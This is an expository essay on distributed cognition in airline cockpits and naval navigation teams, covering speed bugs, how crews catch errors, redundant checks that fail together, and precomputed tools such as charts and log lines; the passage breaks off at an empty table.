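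Speech is the least durable medium, but pilots can listen without taking their eyes off what they are doing. Hutchins notes that cockpit work often overtaxes their eyes and underuses their hearing. When the pilot flying repeats the numbers, the other pilot can also check them. A spoken speed, like a bearing on the ship's phone circuit, only has to last until somebody records it in a more durable form.

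Durable media also preserve mistakes. Hutchins says that a "properly set" bug is much less likely than a pilot's memory to lose the speed, but a bug wrongly set to 118 will stay at 118. The pilots may notice the error because they know roughly which speeds are normal for an airplane of that weight, so their memory can be useful even if it is too vague to replace the bugs.

The open card shows the weight the crew decided on as well as the speeds. Either pilot can check at any time whether it is the right card by comparing it with the weight display a few inches above. This check won't reveal an error in the displayed weight, since the crew used the display to choose the card.

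### Reading a position instead of a number

Without bugs, the pilot flying would have to read the speed from the dial, recall the speed for the next change, compare the two, and recall which flap setting to ask for. With bugs, the pilot only has to see how close the needle is to a marker. The numbers on the scale no longer matter much, because the bugs divide the dial into regions:

- Above 227 knots, the airplane can fly with its slats and flaps retracted.
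- Between 227 and 177, it needs the slats.
- Between 177 and 152, it needs flaps at 11 or 15 degrees.
- Between 152 and 128, it needs flaps at 28 or 40 degrees.
- Below 128, it is dangerously slow.

Hutchins says that pilots construct these regions as they look at the dial, using what they know about each bug. Nothing printed on the dial identifies the regions.

On final approach, both pilots rely on a fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug" inside the instrument. It shows the target speed given to the autothrottle, which controls engine power, and to the flight director, which shows the pilot what attitude to fly. At 500 feet, the pilot not flying must report the altitude, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent, as in "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", where "seven" means 700 feet per minute. The same pilot must also speak up whenever the speed is more than five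 knots off the target.

The pilot can see whether the airplane's speed is within limits without reading a number or subtracting. The base of the orange bug covers about ten knots on this part of the scale, five on either side of the target. If the target is 128 knots, the speed is within limits when the needle points to any part of the base, from 123 to 133. At 121 knots, seven below the target, the needle points outside the base.

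The pilot flying, who is watching the glide path and the alignment with the runway, then hears "five knots fast" and does not have to look at the airspeed dial. Other researchers have since traced similar changes of form. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (2019), a cockpit case study, includes changes between sound and sight, and cases where an approximate meaning becomes a distance on an instrument.

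Hutchins bases his claim that the cockpit remembers its speeds on these examples. He suspects that the pilots also partly remember the speeds in the ordinary sense, but argues that a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how the crew extends the flaps at the right speeds. It would mainly explain why a cockpit needs so many things outside the pilots' heads.

We can test this claim by imagining the loss of one store at a time. If both pilots forget the numbers after setting the bugs, they can still fly the approach. If a bug slips, they can reset it from the card or the other dial. But the bugs are useless if the pilots forget what they are for. The instruments and cards hold the values for this landing, while the pilots supply knowledge that applies to every landing. It is fair to say that the cockpit remembers the values, as long as this doesn't suggest that the instruments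 and cards would be enough without the pilots' knowledge.

Hutchins's description seems to differ in more than wording from one that calls the bugs memory aids, because the two suggest different predictions. If bugs help pilots remember, pilots who use them should be better at reciting the speeds, but if bugs replace part of the remembering, those pilots might be no better, or even worse. Hutchins reports no test of these predictions, and says that without more evidence we cannot know how long the pilots' own memories last or how good they are.

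### Two benefits that nobody planned

Hutchins thought the designers of the orange bug never anticipated its use as a ten-knot ruler. He asked the engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 about it. The specifications gave the width of the pointer's tip but not of its base, which the drawings showed just fitting between the large tick marks, ten knots apart. The engineers wanted a pointer that was easy to find but would never cover more than one large tick mark, because a wider one could make the scale hard to read.

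The engineers were solving a legibility problem, and pilots used the result for something else. The match between the bug and the five-knot limit may not be pure luck, since people who draw scales and people who write rules both like round numbers. But Hutchins's evidence has gaps. The engineer was describing a Boeing instrument, whereas the MD-80 came from another manufacturer, and Hutchins does not report how many pilots judge the speed this way.

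This trick is good evidence that people find uses for whatever tools they have, but weaker evidence that the decomposition evolved. The engineers chose the pointer's width for their own reasons, so its usefulness to pilots does not explain it. Pilots may well have kept the habit because it worked, but Hutchins does not trace how it began or spread.

The other benefit comes from having one pilot call for the flaps while the other moves the handle, which Hutchins thinks began as a way to let the pilot flying keep their hands on the controls. The pilot who moves the handle has a separate airspeed dial and sets its bugs independently. If the pilot flying asks for 15 degrees too early or too late, the needle on the other pilot's dial will be in the wrong region, and that pilot can question the request. The exchange can also expose a badly set bug. For example, if the pilot flying has set the second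 bug at 177 and the other pilot has set it at 197, a call that seems well timed on the first pilot's dial will seem late on the other's.

A pilot working alone could make the same comparison twice, but would see the same misplaced bug both times, so the benefit is real whether or not anyone intended it. The claim that nobody intended it is less certain, because Hutchins infers the rule's original purpose from how the airplane handles and cites no record of why the rule was adopted.

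### How far the evidence goes

Hutchins took the procedures from a major airline's operations manual and used his fieldwork to explain them. A manual is good evidence of what crews should do but weaker evidence of what they do when they are tired or air traffic control keeps changing the plan. Hutchins couldn't identify the manuals because they were proprietary, which makes his account harder to check, though he says airlines differ only in minor ways.

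The account also describes an approach that goes well. Hutchins never saw a crew miss the speeds, so he had no such failures to compare with the successes. He shows that the pilots have many opportunities to notice a discrepancy, but not how often they take them. He acknowledges that the number of extra checks a crew makes may depend on the time available and on whether the pilots feel that things are going well. That could be a weakness, because pilots who don't suspect that a number is wrong will feel that things are going well.

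The speed paper has no transcript, although his separate study of a crew in a Boeing 727 simulator does use one. The equipment has also changed, and Airbus and Boeing displays now show calculated take-off speeds on an electronic speed tape, according to the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation.

Some independent support comes from *A coordenação como um fenômeno cognitivo distribuído e situado em cockpits* (Henriqson, Saurin and Bergstrom, 2010), a study of how pilots coordinate with each other and with automation. In its take-off script, the pilot flying waits until the speed reaches a bug and then asks for the flaps to go up, and the other pilot raises them. This is Hutchins's landing procedure in reverse, so the practice is not limited to one airplane or one phase of flight.

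### How speed calculations go wrong

Eder Henriqson, the first of those three researchers, has more than ten years' experience as a pilot and flight instructor. He studied the calculation of take-off speeds, which also depend on weight. A crew needs to know V1, the highest speed at which it can still stop on the runway, and the rotation speed, at which it raises the nose. Airbus lists running off the runway, striking the ground with the tail and failing to clear obstacles among the risks of taking off at the wrong speed.

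The fieldwork was more systematic than Hutchins's in some respects. Henriqson and colleagues drew on studies from 2007 to 2010 that included about 60 hours of interviews, observations of 64 simulated flights and 12 legs of ordinary airline flights in South America and Europe. They also took part in training courses for two families of modern airliner. Henriqson's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), identifies 12 typical ways in which the calculation of take-off speeds fails. It also identifies four more general vulnerabilities:

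- The cockpit's representations are always partial and incomplete.
- Some steps require people to interpret information as well as pass it on.
- People and machines do not coordinate in one standard way.
- The controls meant to prevent failures are precise but inadequate.

The "joint cognitive system" in the thesis's title is people and technology working together as one system. The approach draws heavily on Hutchins and treats people and machines as equal contributors to the outcome. Hutchins's paper mostly explains why the speeds remain available until the crew needs them, while Henriqson's work is about how a wrong speed can get through the same sort of system.

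The first vulnerability follows from how Henriqson and colleagues describe a cockpit. In their account, neither a machine nor a person represents the world perfectly. Each pilot's working picture is the overlap between what the machine displays and what that pilot has in mind, and the pilots' shared picture is the overlap between their two working pictures. Two pilots can therefore agree with each other and with their instruments and still miss an important fact.

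In a case described by the Flight Safety Foundation, a dispatcher gave a crew a take-off weight of 120,000 kilograms when the airplane weighed 210,183. The crew called V1 at 114 knots instead of 136 and rotated at 125 instead of 140, but recovered from the error. Checking the speeds against the stated weight would not have exposed the mistake, because the weight was wrong. Even a precise check is inadequate if both figures come from the same source.

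Similar errors have happened on other flights. The same article discusses a report on 20 international and 11 Australian accidents and incidents in which crews calculated or entered take-off figures wrongly. These counts don't give an error rate, because they leave out uneventful flights, but they show that a wrong number can go uncorrected through cards, computers and checks until the aircraft is on the runway.

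The second vulnerability limits what readers can conclude from the MD-80 booklet. In Hutchins's account, the pilot matches one weight to another and gets the speeds automatically. Other steps depend more on the pilot's judgment, and even with a well-designed card, the pilot still has to ask whether a figure makes sense.

The third concerns timing, because the benefit of preparing early depends on the plan staying the same. Hutchins's crew prepares its speeds in a quiet part of the flight. In the account by Henriqson and colleagues, the pilots do much of their preparation separately before take-off and then compare the results with a checklist. If the runway changes at the last minute, they have to reprogram the flight computer and hurry.

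Henriqson and colleagues conclude that nobody should design coordination as a strict choreography. They want procedures that leave crews room to adapt, which seems sensible given problems like a late runway change. But they go too far when they say that researchers should abandon cause-and-effect analysis of coordination because it only makes the process more rigid. Hutchins's account of the bugs is largely causal, and it explains well why an interruption does more damage to a number in memory than to a marker on a dial.

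### Speeds and habits

In *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* (2015), Wolff-Michael Roth, Timothy Mavin and Ian Munro raised a further objection to both Hutchins's paper and the take-off study, which appeared as an article in 2011. They argued that tracing information between pilots and instruments leaves out much of what flying consists of.

The researchers recorded pilots thinking aloud and the discussions that followed the pilots' twice-yearly simulator assessments. They also showed pilots recordings of their own simulator flights and asked them to recall what had happened. They found that a considerable amount of flying relies on bodily knowledge, in which each movement leads into the next. They call these sequences "kinetic melodies", a term also associated with Luria, whose idea of a functional system Hutchins had borrowed.

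The sequences are easiest to notice when they go wrong. Pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft can start a sequence in one cockpit that they learned in another. On this view, the cockpit can "forget" the correct speed even if the pilot knows it and the instruments show it, because the pilot's hands and eyes follow the order that suits the other airplane.

Roth and colleagues also distinguish an interaction from a transaction. In their terms, an interaction is an exchange of information between things that a researcher can describe separately. In a transaction, the description of each thing already involves the others, which they compare to a set of equations whose variables cannot be separated. If pilots and instruments are like that, a researcher can't describe the pilot first, then the dial, and then add the information that passes between them.

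This is a reasonable challenge to Hutchins, who does describe the media one by one. He says a pilot sees meaningful regions on the dial by applying a schema, a learned pattern for interpreting it. Roth and colleagues reply in a note that if schemas were all that mattered, a hobby golfer with the same schemas as Tiger Woods would move like Woods.

The golf comparison works better for movement than for reading a dial. A pilot who looks at the needle and knows what the bugs mean doesn't need athletic skill to see that the needle has nearly reached one. The separate descriptions are also useful because they explain why the bugs hold a number better than speech does, and the 2015 findings don't contradict that. The think-aloud and recall evidence also has a weakness, since people often find it hard to put practiced movements into words.

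The objection is stronger for timing. A bug at 177 preserves the speed but makes no sound when the needle passes it, so someone has to look at the right moment. Hutchins explains in detail what pilots see when they look at the dial but says much less about what prompts them to look. A habit from another airplane could easily lead them to look too late.

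## How do crews catch mistakes when each person does only part of the task?

If one pilot forgets to look at the airspeed dial, the other may speak up. Navigation teams rely on the same kind of help. Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error" in the teams they observed, although every team did its job satisfactorily. The teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves, so the high error rate was not apparent from the finished positions.

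Seifert and Hutchins think errors are inevitable because a navigation team has to train new members while it plots the ship's position, and people who are learning make mistakes. Experienced sailors leave and beginners replace them, and people can generally learn how a team works together only by being in one.

"Virtually all" covers only the errors that the researchers recognized. Their recordings would have helped them find mistakes that the team missed, but a recording doesn't reveal every mistake. If a sailor misreads a bearing by half a degree, the line through a landmark 2,000 yards away shifts by about 17 yards, and probably nobody notices. The finding is more reliable for large errors, which are also the ones that endanger the ship.

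### What it takes to notice an error

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error:

- **Access:** The person must be able to see or hear the mistake, or some sign of it.
- **Knowledge or expectation:** The person must know how to do the job, or at least have some idea of what the result should be.
- **Attention:** The person must be watching and comparing what happens with what should happen.
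- **Perspective:** People who use the same information for different purposes notice different things wrong with it.

Suppose a sailor sights a landmark to the southwest, at 225 degrees, but swaps two digits and reports 252. The number alone doesn't reveal the mistake, but on the chart its line misses the ship's true position by about 900 yards, and the other two bearing lines make the error obvious.

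The sailor could have caught this mistake too, since 252 is closer to west than to southwest. Seifert and Hutchins say that bearing takers often miss such errors because they work like "meter readers", without thinking of the number as a direction. One remedy would be to show them the full 360-degree circle instead of the small part of the scale in their sights.

But a sailor who expects a certain bearing may be more likely to read that bearing off the scale. This would weaken the plotter's check, which relies on the sailors not adjusting their readings to make the lines meet. Seifert and Hutchins treat the choice as a trade-off that depends on what the team needs most.

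Whether a team member can catch someone else's mistake depends on what Hutchins calls the horizon of observation, the part of the team's work that the member can see or hear. A bearing taker on one side of the ship can hear the other side's reports over the phone but can't see the chart. Seifert and Hutchins found that team members caught many errors by watching and listening to the people around them. Each member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process he could contribute to, as well as for his own job. A team can potentially catch more errors when its members do more of their work within sight or hearing of one another.

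### Promotion follows the bearings

Sailors take bearings before they move up to plotting, so whoever receives a faulty bearing has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins point out that navigation does not require this overlap in experience, and apparently nobody planned it.

Overlapping knowledge helps crews diagnose mistakes as well as detect them. A plotter who has never taken a bearing might know only that the lines did not meet, but one who used to read the same scale can guess that 252 should have been 225 and ask the sailor about that mistake.

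Seifert and Hutchins give an example of diagnosis from a different navigation problem. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbor, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbor entrance. A more experienced sailor saw at once that the ship could not sail west to that point and still be back in time.

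If the ship was one hour from harbor, for example, it had three hours to spare and could spend half of them going west. After an hour and a half it would be two and a half hours from harbor, with exactly that much time left. The novice's point was four hours from harbor, so going there and back would take seven hours. He had measured correctly but had solved the more familiar problem of how far away a place is. The experienced sailor could see this because he knew the purpose of the calculation and how beginners tend to approach it.

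Everyone who hears a correction can also learn from it, including novices who will soon do the same job. But Seifert and Hutchins noticed that feedback was sometimes just a complaint or an instruction to do better. The person who catches an error has their own job to do and may not have time to explain what went wrong.

Promotion mostly helps senior crew members catch the mistakes of junior ones. A plotter who has taken bearings can recognize a bearing taker's mistakes, but a new bearing taker has never plotted and is less likely to recognize the plotter's. Some ships partly fill this gap with an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the others do them and checks whether the result fits the world outside.

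This explanation of how the teams caught so many errors is plausible, but Seifert and Hutchins had no comparison group. Teams from a navy that trained plotters ashore and never had them take bearings would provide one. If those teams caught just as many errors, the three lines and the open phone circuit might be enough, even without plotters who had earlier worked as bearing takers.

### Three people listening to one radio

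In a cockpit, the horizon of observation includes the radio. In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit*, Hutchins and Tove Klausen analyze a short excerpt from a simulated Boeing 727 flight with a crew of three. The captain and first officer sit side by side at the front. The second officer, or flight engineer, sits behind the first officer at a panel of gauges for systems such as fuel and electrical power.

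In the excerpt, the captain misses an instruction from air traffic control and the first officer supplies it. The first officer heard the instruction because he was listening to the same frequency, and he knew what to listen for because the two pilots take turns flying and handling the radio. Members of the ship's navigation team also learn one another's jobs by doing them, but they do so by moving up from one job to the next.

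The second officer also overheard air traffic control and added thrust, so the pilots didn't have to ask for it during a busy moment. He knew from listening to the controller why the airplane needed more thrust, which he might not have learned from a request for a new throttle setting. But if he had misunderstood the controller, he would have acted on the mistake just as promptly. One excerpt can't show how often crews help each other this way.

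*The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System* (Hazlehurst, 2003) examines how the 727 crew completes another part of its work, the checklist before take-off, despite interruptions. The second officer reads each item aloud, one or both pilots check it and answer, and the second officer verifies the answer before moving on. The crew should already have set everything on the list, so the checklist gives each setting a second check and involves a second person in it.

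In Hazlehurst's video of a practicing airline crew, the second officer called the checklist item "Compass indicators" just as the captain, who was steering toward the runway, became unsure where to turn. The first officer helped the captain look for the taxiway, then tried to return to the compass item, but the ground controller called with directions. Once the captain had found the way, the second officer repeated the call, and the first officer answered about fifteen seconds after the original one. The second officer had kept the crew's place in the checklist while the pilots looked out of the window. A pilot running the same checklist silently and alone could easily have returned to the wrong line.

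A crew of three can still miss a mistake. In a simulator experiment that John Lauber described in 1984 and Hazlehurst retells, a crew had to dump fuel to get down to a landing weight of 570,000 pounds. The flight engineer calculated that this would take four and a half minutes, about a third of the time it needed. The captain accepted the figure without comment. The engineer stopped dumping after three minutes, was dissatisfied and began to recalculate, but a hydraulic failure interrupted him.

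The captain later saw that the weight indicator read 647,000 pounds and decided to land anyway. The engineer rechecked his calculations and announced that the weight computer must be wrong. The simulated airplane landed 77,000 pounds too heavy. Both men had access to the evidence but took a long time to attend to it, and the engineer then drew the wrong conclusion. The difference between the two weights, like a large triangle on a chart, was a sign of an error, but he could not tell from it which figure was wrong.

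Overlap also has drawbacks, even when it works. Seifert and Hutchins note that a wide horizon of observation increases distraction, since people hear much that is irrelevant to their own task. Teaching several people the same job adds to the cost of training. An evaluator who takes no part in the calculation often notices errors later than a participant could have, and the team loses a skilled worker. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

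### When members are too easily persuaded

Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that too much communication can make a group worse at noticing its mistakes, even if talking takes no time or effort. Each member of his simulated communities is a small network whose units stand for ideas about a situation. Links determine which ideas support each other and which conflict. For a light seen at night, for example, "it is a buoy" would support "it is anchored" and conflict with "it is a ship".

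Once a network leans toward one interpretation, the ideas that fit together strengthen one another and suppress the rest. The network then gives too little weight to evidence for the alternative, which is called confirmation bias. The interpretation a network reaches by itself depends on its links, the evidence it receives and which ideas are active at the start. Networks that differ in any of these are likely to reach different interpretations unless they communicate too much.

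Hutchins then connected the networks and repeatedly restarted the same community, each time increasing the members' influence on one another. According to passages from his book reproduced in the blog post *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), the networks quickly settled in groups on one interpretation or another, then responded only a little to new evidence. Hutchins concluded that a community with extremely rich communication would have a stronger confirmation bias than any individual mind.

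He was unsure whether real people ever communicate richly enough for this to happen. His closest human evidence is a 1982 study in which Robert Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to describe a suspect they had all seen. The group descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more false details, some of them stereotyped.

*Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes later simulations by Robin Glinton and others that make the role of trust easier to calculate. Many simulated agents try to decide whether a single fact is true. A few agents receive readings from an unreliable sensor, and the rest hear only from their neighbors. An agent adopts a belief when its probability estimate passes a threshold, and then tells its neighbors.

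Suppose an agent is undecided, at a probability of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the agent assumes that its neighbors are right 60 percent of the time, each report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. It takes four agreeing neighbors to change the agent's mind, because three would bring the odds only to about 3.4 to 1. If the agent assumes that they are right 85 percent of the time, one neighbor is enough. Either way, the agent treats each report as new evidence, even if all its neighbors are passing on the same sensor reading.

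Glinton and colleagues found that beliefs hardly spread when trust was very low. As trust rose, one agent's change of belief set off larger cascades, whatever the shape of the network, although the effect was weaker in hierarchies. At very high trust, large cascades became frequent. These results show how a group can become more unanimous without better evidence. The agents are far simpler than a navigator or a pilot, though, so the results can't be used to decide how much a real crew should communicate.

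### Checks that fail together

Pilots' reports of flying at the wrong altitude show something similar in real cockpits. Controllers separate aircraft mainly by assigning them different altitudes, usually at least 1,000 feet apart, and pilots must stay within 300 feet of the one they are given. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) examines 100 reports from airline pilots who strayed beyond that limit. The reports came from a confidential NASA system that grants pilots limited immunity from legal action.

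US Airways counted 39,704 altitude deviations among the 104,880 incidents reported to the system from 1983 to 1990, and attributed 33,992 of the deviations to flight crews.

A new altitude normally goes through several checks. One pilot reads the controller's instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes. The other pilot usually hears both the instruction and the readback. One pilot then enters the altitude in a window on the instrument panel, where both can see it. During the climb or descent, a pilot calls out when the airplane is 1,000 feet from the new altitude. A light comes on as the airplane approaches, an alarm sounds if it strays from the assigned altitude, and the controller can follow its altitude on radar.

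Half of the reports came from conventional cockpits and half from "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays and computers that can fly a programmed route. The researchers assigned up to five contributing factors to each report. The table shows how many of the 50 reports for each type of cockpit involved some of the main factors.

| Factor | Conventional | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Controller missed an incorrect read-back | 21 | 12 |
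| Crew coordinated poorly | 19 | 14 |
| One pilot was off the controller's frequency | 11 | 9 |
| Crew skipped a cross-check | 8 | 13 |
| Crew did not monitor the autopilot | 6 | 10 |
| Workload was high | 7 | 10 |
| Crew had trouble programming the flight computer | 0 | 14 |

These figures cannot show how often checks fail, because pilots chose whether to report a mistake and had little reason to report one they caught at once. The pilots' accounts are more useful, since they show how several checks can fail for the same reason.

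In one account, a controller near Denver told a crew to cross a certain point at 13,000 feet. The first officer entered 11,000 into the flight computer and later set the altitude window to match. The captain thought the airplane was descending too slowly. He checked the window, which showed 11,000, and asked the first officer, who confirmed it. The crew also usually crossed that point at 11,000, so the captain descended faster until the controller pointed out the mistake.

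The captain had three apparent confirmations, but two of them, the window and the answer, depended on the first officer's mistake. The third, the usual altitude, couldn't confirm the instruction because it would have been the same whatever the controller had said that day. Palmer and colleagues note that the crew could have asked the controller to confirm the instruction. The controller was the only person involved whose information did not come from the cockpit.

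Shared experience can also mislead both pilots. A tired crew leaving Atlanta had clearance to only 4,000 feet but climbed to 4,800 before noticing, because controllers there had always cleared them higher before they reached 4,000. Seifert and Hutchins list expectation among the things that help people detect errors, but here both pilots wrongly expected to be cleared higher.

In other cases, one distraction removed two checks. In one, both pilots of a glass-cockpit airliner were looking at the flight computer while the airplane descended toward 15,000 feet. The captain made a programming error, and the airplane began an unexpected turn. He disconnected the autopilot to stop the turn, which also canceled the automatic level-off. The pilots had noticed the turn immediately, but the airplane descended to 14,500 feet before they realized that it had not leveled off. Palmer and colleagues suggest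 that people find it much harder to notice that an expected event hasn't happened, especially if they don't expect it right away.

Redundancy can discourage people from checking. One captain described descending 500 feet too low because he assumed the first officer was watching the altitude, while the first officer assumed the autopilot was handling it.

A second pilot's check can catch far fewer errors than that pilot's average suggests if both pilots tend to miss errors at the same times. As an invented example, suppose each of two pilots misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 percent of errors. But suppose each misses 2 percent in quiet periods and 82 percent in busy ones, independently within each period, and a tenth of all errors occur in busy periods. Each pilot still misses 10 percent overall, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10, but now nearly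 7 percent of errors get past both of them, almost all in busy periods.

Palmer and colleagues describe checking as a "luxury" task that tired or busy crews drop first. An airplane can reach the right altitude without anyone checking, so skipping the check usually has no consequences for the pilot. Seifert and Hutchins similarly write that a heavy workload on a ship may cause more errors and leave people with less attention for catching them.

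One airline normally requires the pilot who accepts a new altitude to set it, announce it and keep pointing at the altitude window until the other pilot looks and repeats it. Palmer and colleagues favor formal procedures of this kind because each pilot then knows that the other knows the altitude. However, a pilot who was off the frequency and didn't hear the controller can confirm only that the window matches what the first pilot said. Palmer and colleagues therefore also recommend minimizing the time that only one pilot is on the radio.

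### Seeing only one subtask

Workers who see only their own subtask, as in factored cognition, have a very narrow horizon of observation. Bearing takers also see little beyond their own subtask, but this need not ruin the result, because the plotter compares each bearing with others that should agree with it. The plotter also needs a way to ask the bearing taker for the bearing again.

A comparison of this kind is much less useful if somebody has divided the task wrongly. The novice who marked off four hours' travel from the harbor measured the distance correctly. If his whole assignment had been to mark off that distance, an inspector who saw only the assignment and the answer would have approved his work. Only someone who knew that the ship had to be back by 1600 could have seen the problem.

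Sharing all the information with everyone would help with mistakes like the novice's, but it could also spread one person's mistake to the others, as happened near Denver. Crews can reduce this risk by working separately before comparing results, as the ship's radar and navigation teams do. The results must also come from separate sources of information, or a wrong number can still go unnoticed, as the dispatcher's take-off weight did.

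## How much of the thinking was done before the crew arrived?

Crews depend on numbers and drawings that other people worked out, sometimes centuries earlier. A plotter who runs the hoey's arm through the symbol for a church steeple relies on the surveyor who measured its position. A pilot who opens the booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds relies on the engineers who calculated the speeds for that weight.

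Precomputation means doing part of a calculation in advance and storing the result for later use. Hutchins argues that people can prepare the means of computing in advance as well as partial results. A tide table holds results for the reader to look up, such as times and heights, while a chart is a means of computing that the plotter can use to find positions nobody has worked out before.

Navigators have gained much more equipment over the centuries. According to the Encyclopædia Britannica (1911), a navigator in Columbus's time had a compass, an instrument for measuring the height of the sun or a star, two sets of astronomical figures and occasionally "a very incorrect chart". A U.S. Naval Institute article (1954) lists the gyrocompass, accurate chronometers, precomputed tables and radar among the devices that had turned navigation from an art into "just another job to do".

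### What the tools store

| What the crew inherits | Work it saves | Who did the work, and when | How it developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed chart | Measuring where landmarks and hazards are | Surveyors, over several centuries | Gradually, with corrections still arriving |
| Chart projection | Turning directions on a round Earth into angles on flat paper | Gerardus Mercator in 1569, then Edward Wright in 1599 | As one invention that others made practical |
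| Compass card | Dividing the horizon into named or numbered directions | Medieval sailors and instrument makers, then their successors | Gradually, from points to degrees |
| Log line | Dividing distance by time to get speed | Sailors in the 1500s | As one invention with later corrections |
| Deviation table | Allowing for the effect of the ship's steel on a magnetic compass | The ship's own navigators, on an earlier day | By a standard method, repeated for each ship |
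| Entry track | Choosing a route and turning points while under way | The ship's own navigators, before reaching the harbor | Afresh for each entry |
| Speed cards | Calculating safe speeds from weight | Engineers, before the airplane carried passengers | By design, for each type of airplane |

Good charts arrived late. Penobscot Bay History's *Approaches to Navigation* dates the first useful coastal atlases to the late 17th century, when only wealthy captains and owners could afford them. The U.S. Coast Survey did not publish charts of much of the Maine coast until the 1870s and 1880s.

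Even a finished chart has to be kept up to date. The U.S. Naval Institute (1917) advised new navigators to correct their charts from the latest notice to mariners, a bulletin of changes. It wanted them to do this themselves, partly for accuracy and partly so that they would know the corrections. A navigator who only receives the corrected chart may not realize that a buoy has moved.

A chart can also pass on the same omission to everyone who uses it. In 1922 the French battleship *France* was following the approach recommended on the chart when it hit a rock that no surveyor had found, according to *Shipping Wonders of the World*. More bearings would have shown the ship's position on the chart more accurately, but they would not have saved it because the rock was not on the chart.

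The projection is the part of the chart closest to a single invention. Meridians, the north-south lines of longitude, meet at the poles. Mercator drew them parallel, so that a ship holding a constant angle to north follows a straight line on the paper. This stretches east-west distances at latitude φ by a factor of 1/cos φ, and the chartmaker has to stretch north-south distances by the same factor to keep the angles right. The factor is about 1.19 at San Diego and exactly 2 at 60 degrees north.

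Mercator did not explain how to calculate the spacing. Wright, an English mathematician, added up 1/cos φ in small steps of latitude and published a table that any chartmaker could use. In the 1640s Henry Bond, who taught navigation, noticed that Wright's sums matched a table of logarithms of tangents. In 1668, about a century after Mercator's invention, James Gregory proved that the distance from the equator on the chart is proportional to ln tan(45° + φ/2). Sailors could use the charts long before this proof.

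The hoey depends on work already built into the Mercator chart. *Hoey Position Plotter*, a description of the instrument, explains that a true bearing on such a chart is an angle with the meridian. The designer marked the northern and southern halves of the compass on one half-disc so that the user would not have to calculate anything. For example, 225 and 045 are opposite directions along the same line. With an ordinary half-circle protractor, the user might have to subtract 180 from 225 before setting the arm, but the hoey's markings make the subtraction unnecessary.

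Sailors once gave bearings in points, with 32 points to a circle. A mariner in the forum thread *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees* thinks a bearing taken in 1821 would probably have been in points. A point is 11.25 degrees, so rounding to the nearest point can shift a line of position by up to 196 yards if the landmark is 2,000 yards away. Rounding to the nearest degree shifts it by at most 17 yards. Rounding to the nearest quarter point can shift it by about 49 yards, which is still a lot when the nearest hazard is 300 yards away.

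A log line let sailors measure a ship's speed without dividing distance by time, because whoever spaced the knots had already done the division. A sailor threw overboard a flat piece of wood tied to the line, let the line run out while a sandglass emptied, and counted the knots that went by. At one nautical mile per hour, a ship travels 6,076 feet in 3,600 seconds, or about 47 feet in 28 seconds. With a 28-second glass and knots 47 feet apart, a count of five therefore means five nautical miles per hour.

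For a long time, the knots on English log lines were too close together. Early lines had them 42 feet apart for a 30-second glass, which assumed a nautical mile of about 5,000 feet. In 1637 Richard Norwood published a measurement of the Earth that made the mile about 6,120 feet and the correct spacing about 51. A crew using the old line would overestimate the ship's speed by roughly 20 percent. The procedure for using the line eventually stopped changing. Wier and Tahk, in *Heaving the Log*, found the same instructions in the 1826 and 1846 editions of Nathaniel Bowditch's navigation handbook, and think they may date from before 1800.

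The log also changed what a sailor needed to know. Mariners in the *One Knot* thread point out that people used to give the distance between two ports as so many days' sail in a fair wind, which was useful mainly to those who knew the route. With a log, a sailor could work out distance on any route by multiplying speed by time.

Other precomputed results apply to a single ship or voyage. A ship's steel pulls its magnetic compass off by an angle called the deviation, which depends on the ship's heading. To make a deviation table, the navigators turn the ship through a series of headings and compare the compass with known directions. The 19th-century mathematician Archibald Smith found that a short formula describes most of the error:

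deviation = A + B sin θ + C cos θ + D sin 2θ + E cos 2θ

Here θ is the heading by compass. Once the navigators have estimated the five constants from a few headings, they can fill in the rest of the table without turning the ship again. Magnetic north also differs from true north by an angle called variation, which depends on where the ship is. The Newberry Library's *Navigating the Coasts and Seas* includes the astronomer Edmond Halley's chart of variation.

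Before entering a harbor, the navigators draw the planned track on the chart and post graphs of the tides and currents. Hutchins points out that this preparation spreads the mental work over time and changes the task that remains. With the track already on the chart, the plotter can see how far the ship is to one side of it and does not have to work out where the ship should be. Pilots do much the same when they set their speed bugs during a quiet part of the descent.

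A course guide to Hutchins's cockpit paper lists "amortization of complexity" among the processes the paper identifies. In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over time. If engineers spent 1,000 hours on a set of speed cards that pilots used for a million landings, the engineers' work would come to 3.6 seconds per landing. Precomputation is worthwhile when the same problem recurs often and changes little each time, but printing a card for every possible combination of runway, wind and traffic would be unworkable.

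### The three-minute rule

Some shortcuts are rules rather than physical tools. To find the ship's speed with the three-minute rule, navigators measure how many yards it covered in three minutes and drop the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. They can also multiply the speed in knots by 100 to predict how many yards the ship will travel before the next fix. At 10 knots, that is 1,000 yards.

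In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, Hutchins (2010) explains why the rule works. Three minutes is one-twentieth of an hour, and 100 yards is very nearly one-twentieth of a nautical mile. A ship's speed in knots is therefore about equal to the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes. He adds that almost all ship navigators know the rule but few know why it works.

More exactly, a nautical mile is 2,025.4 yards, so a ship moving at v knots for t minutes covers 2,025.4 × v × t / 60 yards, or about 33.8vt. In three minutes, that is 101.3v, so a ship at 10 knots covers 1,013 yards. The rule's 13-yard error is smaller than the error from misreading a bearing by half a degree at 2,000 yards. But a navigator who relied on the rule for an hour at that speed without a fix would be about 250 yards out.

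The table shows what happens with other intervals and units.

| Time between fixes | Unit of distance | Distance covered for each knot of speed |
|---|---|---|
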